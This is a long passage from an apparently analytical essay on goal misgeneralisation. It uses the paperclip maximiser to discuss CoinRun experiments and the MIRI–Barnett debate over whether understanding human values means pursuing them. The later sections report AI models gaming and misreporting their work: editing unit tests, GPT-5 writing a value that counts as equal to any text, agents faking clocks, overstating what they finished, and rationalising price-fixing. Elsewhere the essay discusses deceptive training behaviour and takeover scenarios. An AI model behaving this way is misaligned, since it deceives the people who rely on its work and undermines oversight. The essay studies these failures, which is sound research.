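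Their mathematical version of this process helps explain when to expect trouble. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed behaviours, each with a weight. Training raises the weight of whichever behaviour earns the most reward, and the others fade. If two do equally well, the one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead. Training would therefore strengthen an agent's slight initial preference for "go right" over "get the coin", even though both earn the same reward.

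This is probably good news about paperclips, because a present-day language model was trained on an enormous amount of text about offices and so starts with far more weight on something close to our concept than on "small shiny loop". That starting weight may also be why some of the larger models resisted the option-A shortcut, though Mishra and colleagues did not test that explanation. The largest model in their main comparison had 14 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about how often the strongest current models would fail. Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 27 billion parameters, but they had built the two characters in beforehand.

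### Learning several concepts and asking

If the labels fit more than one concept, a system could learn several of them and let people choose the one they mean. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents such a method, called DivDis. A single network learns several rules at once. Each rule has to fit the labelled examples, and a penalty pushes the rules to give independent answers on unlabelled examples from the new setting. People then label a few of those examples to select a rule. In the world of eight objects, four concepts fitted all six labels and differed only on the two microscopic loops, so labelling both loops would identify the right concept.

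In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the misplaced coin. They call the general aim *concept extrapolation*, which means safely extending the concepts an agent learned in training to new environments. Their agent learned from the usual levels which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward information, and produced two guesses about what the reward was for. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

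A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two guesses. In another version, a person could choose the right guess by looking at two pictures, one typical of each. The agent then practised in the new levels, using the chosen guess as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 further levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
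| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of both guesses | 65.42% |
| One guess, after a single human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent reached the coin in 59 per cent of levels, just 3.6 points more than an agent that only moved right at random, which often bumped into the coin on the way. Pursuing the average of the two guesses gained 9.9 points over the random agent, and a single human choice between them raised the gain to 16.2. The final agent also turned back for coins it had passed, which the standard agent did not. It still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. The comparison didn't include an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is hard to tell how many of these misses came from monsters and difficult jumps. The algorithm was proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels,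 Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach further.

These methods usually need unlabelled examples from the new setting, and nobody has a collection of microscopic paperclips. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need these extra examples. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that using the second-best learning algorithm could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that the best choice depended on which unlabelled examples were available. Learning more concepts did not solve this.

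The person who answers also has to understand the question. Someone shown a picture of a molecular clip with no indication of its size could easily choose the wrong concept.

### Caution in unfamiliar cases

Averaging the guesses worked fairly well in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and then go to the end, but it would not work for a maximiser. Suppose a machine gives equal weight to "looped" and "looped and visible". A kilogram of steel makes about 1,600 ordinary clips, which count under both concepts, so the average is 1,600. The same steel makes 1.6 × 10²¹ molecular clips, which count only under the first, so the average is 8 × 10²⁰, and the machine makes the molecular ones. If it used the lower of the two counts instead, it would make ordinary clips. Work on reward models gives this kind of pessimism some support, as Aouad and colleagues note that pessimistic scoring and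 combining several reward models can reduce overoptimisation. But using the lowest count protects us only if the machine's guesses include the right concept or a narrower one.

A more familiar kind of caution is to ask for help when unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it had no clear preference among its possible moves. The agent always did better with this help than without it, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked after reaching the far wall and finding no coin there. It had already run past the coin without hesitating, because seeing a coin in the middle of a level did not make it less sure about going right.

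LeNet classified static with 99.99 per cent confidence for a similar reason. A system's confidence measures how clearly its own concept applies, so it is least useful as a warning when that concept is wrong. Disagreement between several learned concepts is a better warning.

### Rare cases in training

The most direct remedy is more varied training, which works well in simple games. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The variation doesn't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

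Other tasks need more such examples. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the training levels. When a dish marked the usual place instead of a corner, about 1 per cent was enough. This is partly because rare levels have little effect on the average score. If an agent can score at most 1 point per level and the cheese is away from its usual place in 1 per cent of levels, ignoring the cheese lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.01 points. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible score may never correct the error.

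Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. A second program searches for levels with high regret, and the agent practises on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of the corner, so those rare levels become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of this method, the trained agent does nearly as well as possible on every mixture of levels.

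Real versions of the method were less reliable but still helped. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1 per cent of levels were revealing, while standard training needed 10 per cent. The strongest version, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, did well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. In a harder game with keys and chests, a version that had to estimate the best score did worse than standard training. If there were no revealing levels, the method failed unless the second program could create some.

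The remedy also relies on a correct reward in the unusual levels, which a game can supply automatically. For paperclips, the method would find odd cases, such as a microscopic clip, but somebody would have to decide how to score them.

Retraining a model after a mistake is found is less dependable than including the rare cases from the start. Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for another 200 steps with the answers shuffled. Some recovered almost completely on mathematics, but two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84 per cent of general-knowledge questions. Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model whose behaviour depended on the year attached to a task. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its answers for that year, but its answers for 2026 and 2027 stayed as bad as before. Training on 2026 then left its answers for 2027 unchanged. If developers correct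 a system only as new cases arise, each correction could therefore fail to carry over to the next case.

### Changing what a model assumes beforehand

If a model's starting weights determine which of several concepts that fit the data equally well it learns, developers could try to change those weights before training on examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents about how a model should behave and why. They trained two models on different documents, then gave both identical training on preferences between cheeses. One set of documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordable goods, the other to a preference for American ones. Each model then extended the cheese preferences to other subjects in line with its documents. The method directly changes a learner's inductive bias, and it would be easy to adapt to paperclips by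 explaining what they are for before showing any examples.

*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up on a much larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, was partly encouraging. It found that training on conversations instilled the desired traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations, and that teaching the reasons for a behaviour could improve how it generalised. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less favourable result with different documents, which described AI systems behaving well or badly. The effects tended to disappear after further training in reasoning, and they did not carry over to realistic tests of conversations and agents.

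In *emergent misalignment*, training a language model on a narrow subject such as harmful advice makes it behave badly much more generally. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this alongside goal misgeneralisation. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of using limited data about good behaviour to prevent this and other kinds of misgeneralisation. They found a consistent trade-off across the methods, so developers can't yet count on limiting what a model learns from its examples without giving something up.

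## Whether an AI that understands a concept will pursue it

A very capable machine might acquire an accurate concept of a paperclip just by reading what people have written about offices. If it then made what people call paperclips, the gap between its concept and ours would close by itself.

In 2003, Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could work out the real intention behind a request. He also thought it could estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. Deciding whether a clip too small to see is a paperclip would be easy by comparison. But the machine would still have to aim at what people intend, because it could understand a request perfectly and then do something else.

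Turner (2022) argues in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that a smart AI may well know what we want but will act on that knowledge only if its goal matches ours. He is responding to a common hope that such a smart AI would know what we wanted. He takes an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into computing equipment to maximise its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. The AI could predict that people would object, but letting them keep some of the planet would still make a proof less likely.

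This reply shows only that the gap could stay open. Its premise is that a mind can know what its maker intended without being motivated by it. A research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, points out a similar case in humans: we know what natural selection "intended" sex for, but we don't find contraceptives abhorrent. The premise would be less plausible if machines' goals reliably moved towards their makers' intentions as their understanding improved, without anyone training them to do so.

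### Loosemore's checking code

In 2015, Loosemore called the machines people fear incoherent. One of his targets was an AI that tries to make people happy by forcing them into bottles of dopamine. He wrote that if a person suggested this, others would take it as a sign of insanity, and he asked why we should call it superintelligence in a machine.

Loosemore blamed an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. It holds that once an AI has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong, even when its engineers protest. He argued that a real AI would know that its concepts are imprecise and that it often has to cut its reasoning short, so it would treat a bizarre conclusion as a sign of error.

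This is a good argument about beliefs. If a machine believes that people want to live in bottles, their protests are evidence that it is mistaken. But Minsky's machine has no false belief to correct. A paperclip maximiser could likewise accept that the office manager means something different by "paperclip" and still have no reason to change what it makes.

Loosemore's practical proposal is stronger. Designers could add code that checks each plan and stops any that seems to conflict with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do that before checking whether it was allowed to. In his view, Yudkowsky had designed the machine to fail by ranking efficiency above permission, and a designer could easily reverse the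 order. He later extended the check to everyone on Earth. If people couldn't understand a plan, they would refuse it, and the machine would have to stop.

A rule that the machine must ask people first would prevent the outcome in Yudkowsky's story, provided the machine could tell asking from manipulating. One critic replied that the machine's concept of giving people a choice might match ours in every example but differ in an odd case, such as psychological pressure applied through text alone. Loosemore answered that this couldn't happen in a system he called *swarm relaxation*, where a very large number of weak constraints together determine each concept and no single one is decisive. Manipulation would count as force because of its many links to deception and harm. He believed that human minds work this way, which gave him about seven billion working examples, compared with none for a general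 intelligence based on formal logic.

Loosemore's defence therefore depends on the claim that many weak constraints leave no surprising edge cases. Neural networks are the closest thing anyone has built to his design, and he cited the success of deep learning to support it. But LeNet's confidence about static and the metamers that Feather and colleagues made are both surprising edge cases, and they count against the claim. He could fairly reply that a network that only classifies images is very different from a whole mind.

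### Which comes first, the goal or the understanding

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the best-known answer to this line of thought in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He discussed a proposal to fix the paperclip problem by programming the AI to "make paperclips in the way that I mean". Programmers would have to write that instruction into an early version of the machine, which he called the seed. The seed would not yet understand people well enough to know what "the way that I mean" refers to, so its goal would be whatever the code specified. By the time its successors understood the programmers, they would already have that goal and no reason to replace it, even if they knew that the programmers regretted it. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence for help writing the seed, because the superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

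This argument assumes that the goal comes first and the understanding later. It would be much less convincing if a machine came to understand people while it was still weak enough for them to correct. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* remembers finding it completely implausible that a seed AI would improve itself within days or months, before anyone had seen anything remotely comparable. The commenter would have made bad predictions by deferring to the writings of Yudkowsky and MIRI.

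In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that, given how language models had developed, MIRI's researchers should probably conclude that alignment is easier than they had thought. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. His argument was about value identification, a step between understanding values and caring about them. It means having a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide one, because it might lie or say nothing. But GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions in words anyone could read.

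Such a model could supply the missing part of Yudkowsky's utility function. A designer could set $c(x)$ to 1 whenever the model, given a full description of an object $x$, classifies it as a paperclip. Nobody would have to write a definition of a paperclip, and the model would probably reject the staple and the one-pound figurine.

Barnett accepted that this wouldn't make an AI care about the answers, but he thought it would give designers something to put into the machine that was about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He offered to bet that AI systems would soon tell valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as people do. Restating the point a year later, he wrote that many people around 2015 had expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

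### What the old texts say

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the difficulty was in shaping its preferences. Human wishes are complicated, so designers have to get something complicated into those preferences, and he argued that an accurate predictive model doesn't put it there. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never said Yudkowsky expected trouble with prediction.

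They argued most over Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which a man in a wheelchair wants to save his mother from a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until the outcome he specified occurs. He asks for his mother to be far from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

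The Pump has no mind, so the story can't show that a clever machine would misunderstand the man. Yudkowsky made this point in a note he added in May 2024, where he also denied that the example was about AI. The denial is harder to accept, because the essay sorts genies partly by their power and intelligence, and discusses what a more intelligent one might do. But the essay also concludes that a safe genie must share the wisher's values, which supports Yudkowsky's account of what he meant.

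Other MIRI texts were more explicit about machines. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warned of a poor fit between what people intend and what they formally specify. Taylor et al. (2016) named two major technical obstacles to alignment. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, called a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* a fairly realistic picture of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

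| Text | On specifying the goal | On getting the AI to pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* | Each correction leaves another disaster open | A safe genie must share our values |
| Soares, on value learning | The specification could fit our intentions poorly | The machine acts as programmed, not as intended |
| Taylor et al. | One of the two major obstacles | The other obstacle is preventing harm when the goal is slightly wrong |
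| Soares, on the broom | Mickey left out other things he cared about | Designers must connect the search for actions to the right goal |

Barnett was right that MIRI's arguments were not only about making an AI care, since all four texts treat specification as difficult. Yudkowsky was also right that none of them predicts a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Soares could also point to another version of his abstract, in which he warns that a machine might understand what its designers meant and still do something else.

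The record on timing favours Barnett. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. This failed prediction concerns the premise on which the argument about the seed depends.

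### Whether a good judge is enough

A machine that can accurately judge what is good might still be of little use. One of Barnett's opponents pointed out that a very short program could phone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this solves alignment. Others replied that a person on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks context, while a language model inside the system could follow its reasoning and evaluate every step. This seems right, but the model would still need some control over what the system does.

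Soares thought an ordinary person's judgement was the wrong standard. He said the difficulty was finding concepts that stay worthwhile when a very powerful machine optimises for them, and that neither people nor GPT-4 could state such concepts directly. He recalled an argument of Yudkowsky's, which can be applied to paperclips. Suppose an AI is unsure whether its goal is to make paperclips or to make whatever its graders call paperclips. It can find out by building something useless that looks exactly like a paperclip. The graders approve, and the AI concludes that its goal is to please graders.

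Experiments by Gao and colleagues support this worry, because answers optimised against a learned judge eventually got worse by the standard the judge was meant to represent. An AI that searched for whichever object took the fewest resources to make and was still classified as a paperclip by a language model could exploit the model's mistakes in the same way. The objection would be much weaker if a judge's verdicts stayed accurate no matter how hard another system searched for errors.

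Part of the dispute was about what "human values" means. Barnett meant the judgements people actually make, while his opponents often meant what people would conclude after long reflection, as in Bostrom's 2003 suggestion. These could differ enormously over how to arrange a civilisation but probably differ very little over paperclips, so Barnett's case is stronger for paperclips than for human values as a whole.

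Yudkowsky wanted to give a superintelligence concepts such as having a low impact on the world, rather than an ordinary person's values. He thought a language model could not learn these concepts from human text because humans don't have such values. A commenter replied that people write about them all the time. The reply shows that a model can learn these concepts, but not that training would make it pursue them.

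Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, took a middle position. He thought that current language models do care about our preferences, and that the problem was making powerful AIs care robustly. He said he would change his mind if there were models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, even without separate filters on their inputs and outputs.

### Why a goal is harder to correct than a belief

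A defender of MIRI's position explained the difference by saying that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A machine that misunderstands steel will make bad predictions about steel, and probably about other metals too, so training it to predict the world will tend to correct the error. That training doesn't correct its preferences in the same way, because a machine can predict how metals behave very well whether or not it wants paperclips.

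A critic replied that training can penalise whatever its designers choose, so if half of the examples reward good behaviour, the AI is under as much pressure to behave well as to get its facts right. The defender answered by describing a machine whose makers want it to produce diamonds but whose real goal is to calculate the digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds for now will help it reach that goal later, it will score as well in training as a machine that values diamonds. The argument assumes that the machine can plan this way. Evidence against it would be a reliable way to tell the two machines apart by looking inside them, or training that consistently produced the one that values diamonds.

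*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* discusses a similar case. Parents punish a small child for stealing a cookie, and both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught" fit the lesson. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that a five-year-old is so bad at predicting when he will get caught that only "never steal" works for him. He may then keep the rule for life. Yudkowsky replied, in what he called a "facile answer", that the Soviets had treated people as products of their training this way, tried to build New Soviet Humans, and failed. That is weak evidence against Alexander, since children do grow up with lasting rules. But his account requires the rule to become fixed before the child is clever enough to tell when he could steal without getting caught.

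One of the commenters on Barnett's post described the choice between goals in terms of simplicity. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal, given what the machine already knows, halves the chance that training will produce it. If the intended goal takes $\ell_i$ bits and a rival that scores equally well takes $\ell_r$, the odds in favour of the intended goal are

$$2^{\,\ell_r-\ell_i}$$

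If "make paperclips" took 30 bits to describe and "make whatever the graders will call paperclips" took 20, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 against the goal people want. A better understanding of the world might shorten the descriptions to 20 and 10 bits, but the odds would stay the same because the difference would still be 10 bits. Understanding helps only if it shortens the description of the intended goal more than those of the alternatives. The formula shows that this difference in length matters, but nobody knows the real lengths, so it can't tell us which goal is more likely.

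In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett went further than in his 2023 post and argued that GPT-4's good behaviour probably wasn't fake. He found it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as other learned properties do, though he granted that the model could conceivably predict morality without caring about it. His view would be less plausible if models often behaved well only when they expected someone to check. Some models already depart from what a user wants and admit it when asked, so a model that understands a request accurately won't necessarily follow it.

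### Turner's diamonds

Later in 2022, Turner proposed a way to use an AI's own understanding to shape its goal. He chose the diamond problem as his test case because it lets designers study whether they can choose an AI's goal without first having to describe a good future. The AI would only need to value diamonds and go on to make a great many, even if it didn't maximise them.

Turner relies on the AI's own concept of a diamond instead of a definition. The AI forms this concept while learning to predict a large and varied collection of data. Its trainers then reward it for reaching and collecting real diamonds in many different settings. In his account, reward strengthens whatever internal calculations led to the rewarded action. If those calculations used the diamond concept, the concept gains influence over later decisions. The trainers try to establish this influence before the AI can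 reason about its own training. Once it can, Bostrom's argument about goals implies that the AI will have a reason to protect its interest in diamonds, which should help the designers.

Turner's plan depends on reward strengthening the AI's concept of diamonds rather than something else that was active at the time. Soares objected that such training would probably also create related interests, such as glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being near diamonds. The agent in CoinRun learned to go right instead of getting the coin, which supports his objection, but that agent started with no concept of a coin. A fairer test would take a model that already understands diamonds, reward it for collecting them, and then offer it uncut diamonds alongside sparkling glass. The result would weaken Soares's objection if the model reliably chose the diamonds, or Turner's plan if it chose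 the glass.

Soares also objected that rewarding a machine for approaching diamonds doesn't teach it to think. To become intelligent, it would need harder tasks, and rewarding success in those would reinforce goals that have nothing to do with diamonds. The objection depends on where the intelligence comes from. Language models acquire much of theirs by learning to predict text, before any training with rewards, which suits Turner's plan.

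Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that language models have roughly human-like goals because they learned by imitating people. Reasoning models are also rewarded for correct answers to difficult problems, much as AlphaZero learned board games by optimising for victory. Salib and Goldstein think this further training could push goals back towards the alien kind that earlier writers feared. They would be wrong about this if models kept the same goals through very long training of this sort, which researchers could check by comparing a model's choices before and after.

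### Why a cleverer machine might want something simpler

In 2024, the researcher Richard Ngo offered a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's reasoning for expecting machines' goals to become stranger as the machines become more intelligent, though he did not fully endorse it. Intelligent minds compress what they know, replacing many separate facts with a few general principles, and the argument assumes that they will compress their goals as well. The simplest goals are to maximise the total amount of one small thing across the universe, so the most intelligent machines would tend to become squiggle maximisers. Ngo compared this with utilitarians who reduce many moral intuitions to the single goal of maximising pleasure. Some of them accept that the best future might consist of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

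Much depends on whether a mind has the same reason to simplify its goals as its beliefs. A simpler theory of planets can predict everything the old one did, but a simpler goal usually leaves out something the agent wanted, so by Bostrom's argument the agent has a reason to resist the change. Simplifying may also save very little, because a machine that has to understand offices needs a concept of a paperclip anyway, and pointing its goal at that concept might take only a few bits more. Most people don't reduce their own values to a simpler goal such as utilitarianism.

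Ngo's argument predicts that more capable systems will have simpler preferences that depend less on context. Researchers could test this by comparing models of different capability. If the more capable models consistently made more nuanced choices, even after long training and reflection, that would count against the argument.

Yudkowsky was less certain about squiggles than his reputation suggests. In the comments, he argued that many goals award a point for each instance of something, which favours making the instances as small as possible. But he added that the instances could be bigger and more complicated, like giant mechanical clocks, and that an AI's goals might even be far more complicated than ours. When Ngo asked for a number, Yudkowsky guessed odds of about 1 to 3 that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles. He thought this was probably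 right to within one or two orders of magnitude. An error of two orders of magnitude in the odds would put the probability anywhere from 0.3 to 97 per cent. He also said that nothing else in his argument depended on the squiggles.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AIs through training without designing what goes on inside them, and that the resulting preferences will be only loosely connected to the training goal. They compare this to our taste for sweet things. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Sucralose would have been hard to predict from the original pressure to eat well, and people buy it knowing that it won't feed them.

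The comparison illustrates knowing without caring well, but it is a weaker guide to how training will turn out. Developers can test an AI, change its examples and train it again, whereas nobody could inspect a half-finished human brain during evolution or notice that a preference was going wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't be enough, because developers can test a machine only while it is too weak to take over, and its preferences may lead it to act quite differently once it has more options. If people could repeatedly and correctly predict, from tests of weaker systems, what much stronger ones would choose in unfamiliar situations, that would count against the book's argument. Some doubt would remain about a machine capable of taking over, because nobody could safely test the prediction on one.

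*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more optimistic, arguing that AIs with alien motivations might still be reliable enough in practice, even outside the situations they were trained on. But its author, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motivations to stop AIs smarter than us from seeking power. If developers have to rely on them for early systems, the essay recommends moving quickly to a different arrangement.

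The two sides disagree about how much error a safe AI can tolerate. For paperclips, that depends on how many the machine is trying to make. If its concept of a paperclip differs slightly from ours, a machine that fills an order for a thousand clips and then stops could deliver a few that don't grip, while a maximiser might make only clips that don't grip.

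## How language models in use treat the letter and the intent of a request

Researchers have asked a language model what it would do if it were a paperclip maximiser. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a model recall moments from 824 works in which a robot or an AI makes an important decision. Most of the works are fiction, but one is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The model turned these moments into questions and wrote several possible answers to each.

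The paperclip question is written in the voice of an AI that exists to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. The AI has noticed that human bodies contain useful atoms, is working out how to take control of mines and power grids, and asks what to do next. Three people marked each of seven possible answers as desirable or undesirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model given a list of ethical rules to apply, gave the same verdicts on all seven. It rejected the two answers that put paperclips above everything else and accepted the other five, one of which was to ask the AI's creators for clarification.

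The researchers then tried to persuade Gemini to give a bad answer. They described a superintelligent AI with orders to make as many paperclips as possible. It could either take over the Earth's entire economy or make paperclips "within reasonable resources". In some versions, the AI had no right to refuse a request. In others, its owner had said that humanity would die out without unlimited paperclips. Gemini marked the takeover as undesirable every time, with or without the list of rules, and once dismissed the owner's warning as unsubstantiated.

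Sermanet and colleagues call this the "Paperclip Paradox". They argue that an AI that misunderstands simple instructions is unlikely to be powerful outside a narrow field. They think their results challenge Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The results count against the factory story as a prediction about language models, because Gemini took "as many as possible" to include the limits an owner would leave unsaid. But they hardly affect the thesis, which is about an AI's goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both expected a superintelligence to know what people meant.

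The questions also don't test the model's concept of a paperclip, because both options produce real paperclips. We can't learn from the answers whether the model would fill an order with clips too small to hold paper.

Another result in the paper separates knowledge from goals more clearly. Without any rules, the model matched people's labels on 79.4 per cent of the answers on which all three people agreed. When the researchers told it to swap its understanding of good and bad, the figure fell to 23.3 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 51 per cent, so the model must have used its knowledge of people's judgements to disagree with them so often. When the model also had a very long list of rules, the figure under the same instruction was 92.3 per cent, perhaps because checking an answer against a specific rule takes less moral judgement.

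A model's stated answer is good evidence that it can apply a concept to a description, but weaker evidence about what it would do. Gemini only had to label sentences, and it probably knew the story already. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing during a business test and rationalised it, although it had described the practice as unethical.

### Tests that contradict the task

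Programming tasks are a better test of how models act, because they usually come with a written description and unit tests, which are small programs that check the results. The description is close to what the person wants, and the tests determine the score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests so that they contradict the descriptions. One task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test passes only if the function returns 3.

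The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could pass the tests only by violating the description, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. A paperclip factory would have the same problem if a customer ordered clips that grip ten sheets but a faulty inspection machine accepted only clips that grip none.

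Zhong and colleagues made two altered versions of each of 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software. In the first version, a single test expected the wrong result. In the second, two tests contradicted each other, so no program could pass both without cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the repairs with one wrong test and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only three of the 103 short problems with one wrong test.

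Models that were better at the original tasks generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cheating was also more common on repairs whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut may require a model to understand the code.

Some models edited the tests, which the instructions had forbidden. Others followed that instruction to the letter. For example, when a test required one value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote a value that counted as equal to any text. In a code comment, it gave the purpose as "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality".

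Of the four failures, the altered test is an example of a badly written definition, which the researchers wrote badly on purpose. A model that follows the test even after being told that the description matters more may have learned the wrong concept of a finished task. If passing the tests and doing the work nearly always went together in training, it could have learned that finishing means passing the tests, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Or it may know exactly what the user wants and try to pass the tests anyway, and counting passes can't show which explanation is correct.

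### The effect of plainer instructions

Changing the instructions gives some evidence about which explanation is right. The table shows how often models cheated under looser and stricter instructions. The first four rows come from Zhong and colleagues. The others come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of two Claude models from 2026. In those tests, the stricter instruction told the model not to cheat.

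| Model | Task | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short problems, contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Short problems, contradictory tests | over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Software repairs, contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Software repairs, contradictory tests | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20% |
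| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | 24% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible tasks in a graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Models cheated less under stricter instructions in every row but one, but the samples may be small. The four figures for Anthropic's coding problems are all multiples of 2.5, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. In that case, the improvement in Opus 4.6 would be a difference of three attempts.

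GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 to 1 per cent when it was told to look for a contradictory test, which shows that it could recognise one in a short problem. The wording of the loosest instruction can explain at most part of the cheating. It asked for a program that both followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that cheated was at least doing half of what it was asked. When the researchers dropped the words about passing the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time.

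So GPT-5 needed a plainer request, not more knowledge of programming. We can't tell from the rates whether it misread the user's intent, wrongly assuming they would prefer a pass, or understood the intent but gave it little weight until the instructions spelled it out.

On the software repairs, giving models a way to give up reduced cheating much more than stricter wording did. In the standard set-up, the system reported failed tests and asked for another attempt, even though the instructions had told the model to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. For the two OpenAI models, at least, much of the cheating seems to have depended on having no accepted way to give up.

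Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at the original tasks. Read-only access to the tests preserved the models' honest performance. It worked best against models that cheated by editing tests, but did not stop tricks like GPT-5's.

It can be hard to tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate shortcut, as one of Opus 4.1's solutions shows. The task was to replace some outdated names in a piece of database software, but the altered test passed only if the old name took priority. The model gave the old name priority and justified this as backward compatibility, which is a common and often good reason to keep old behaviour. A second model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented it to justify passing the test or had misunderstood the task. Across the software repairs, their monitoring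 models caught only 42 to 65 per cent of the cheating.

### Cheating when an honest solution exists

Impossible tasks exaggerate the problem, because a model can succeed at them only by cheating. But METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has also found cheating on tasks that can be completed honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that models such as o3 altered the function that reports the time to trick the scoring system. It is hard to read a request for good software as one that a false clock would satisfy, so these models seem more likely to have understood what was wanted but not pursued it.

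METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, lists reward hacking among the reasons why agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) might act harmfully. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The agents METR studied also did easier versions of some tasks and overstated what they had achieved. An honest misunderstanding could explain why an agent did an easier version of a task, but it is a weaker excuse for falsely claiming to have finished.

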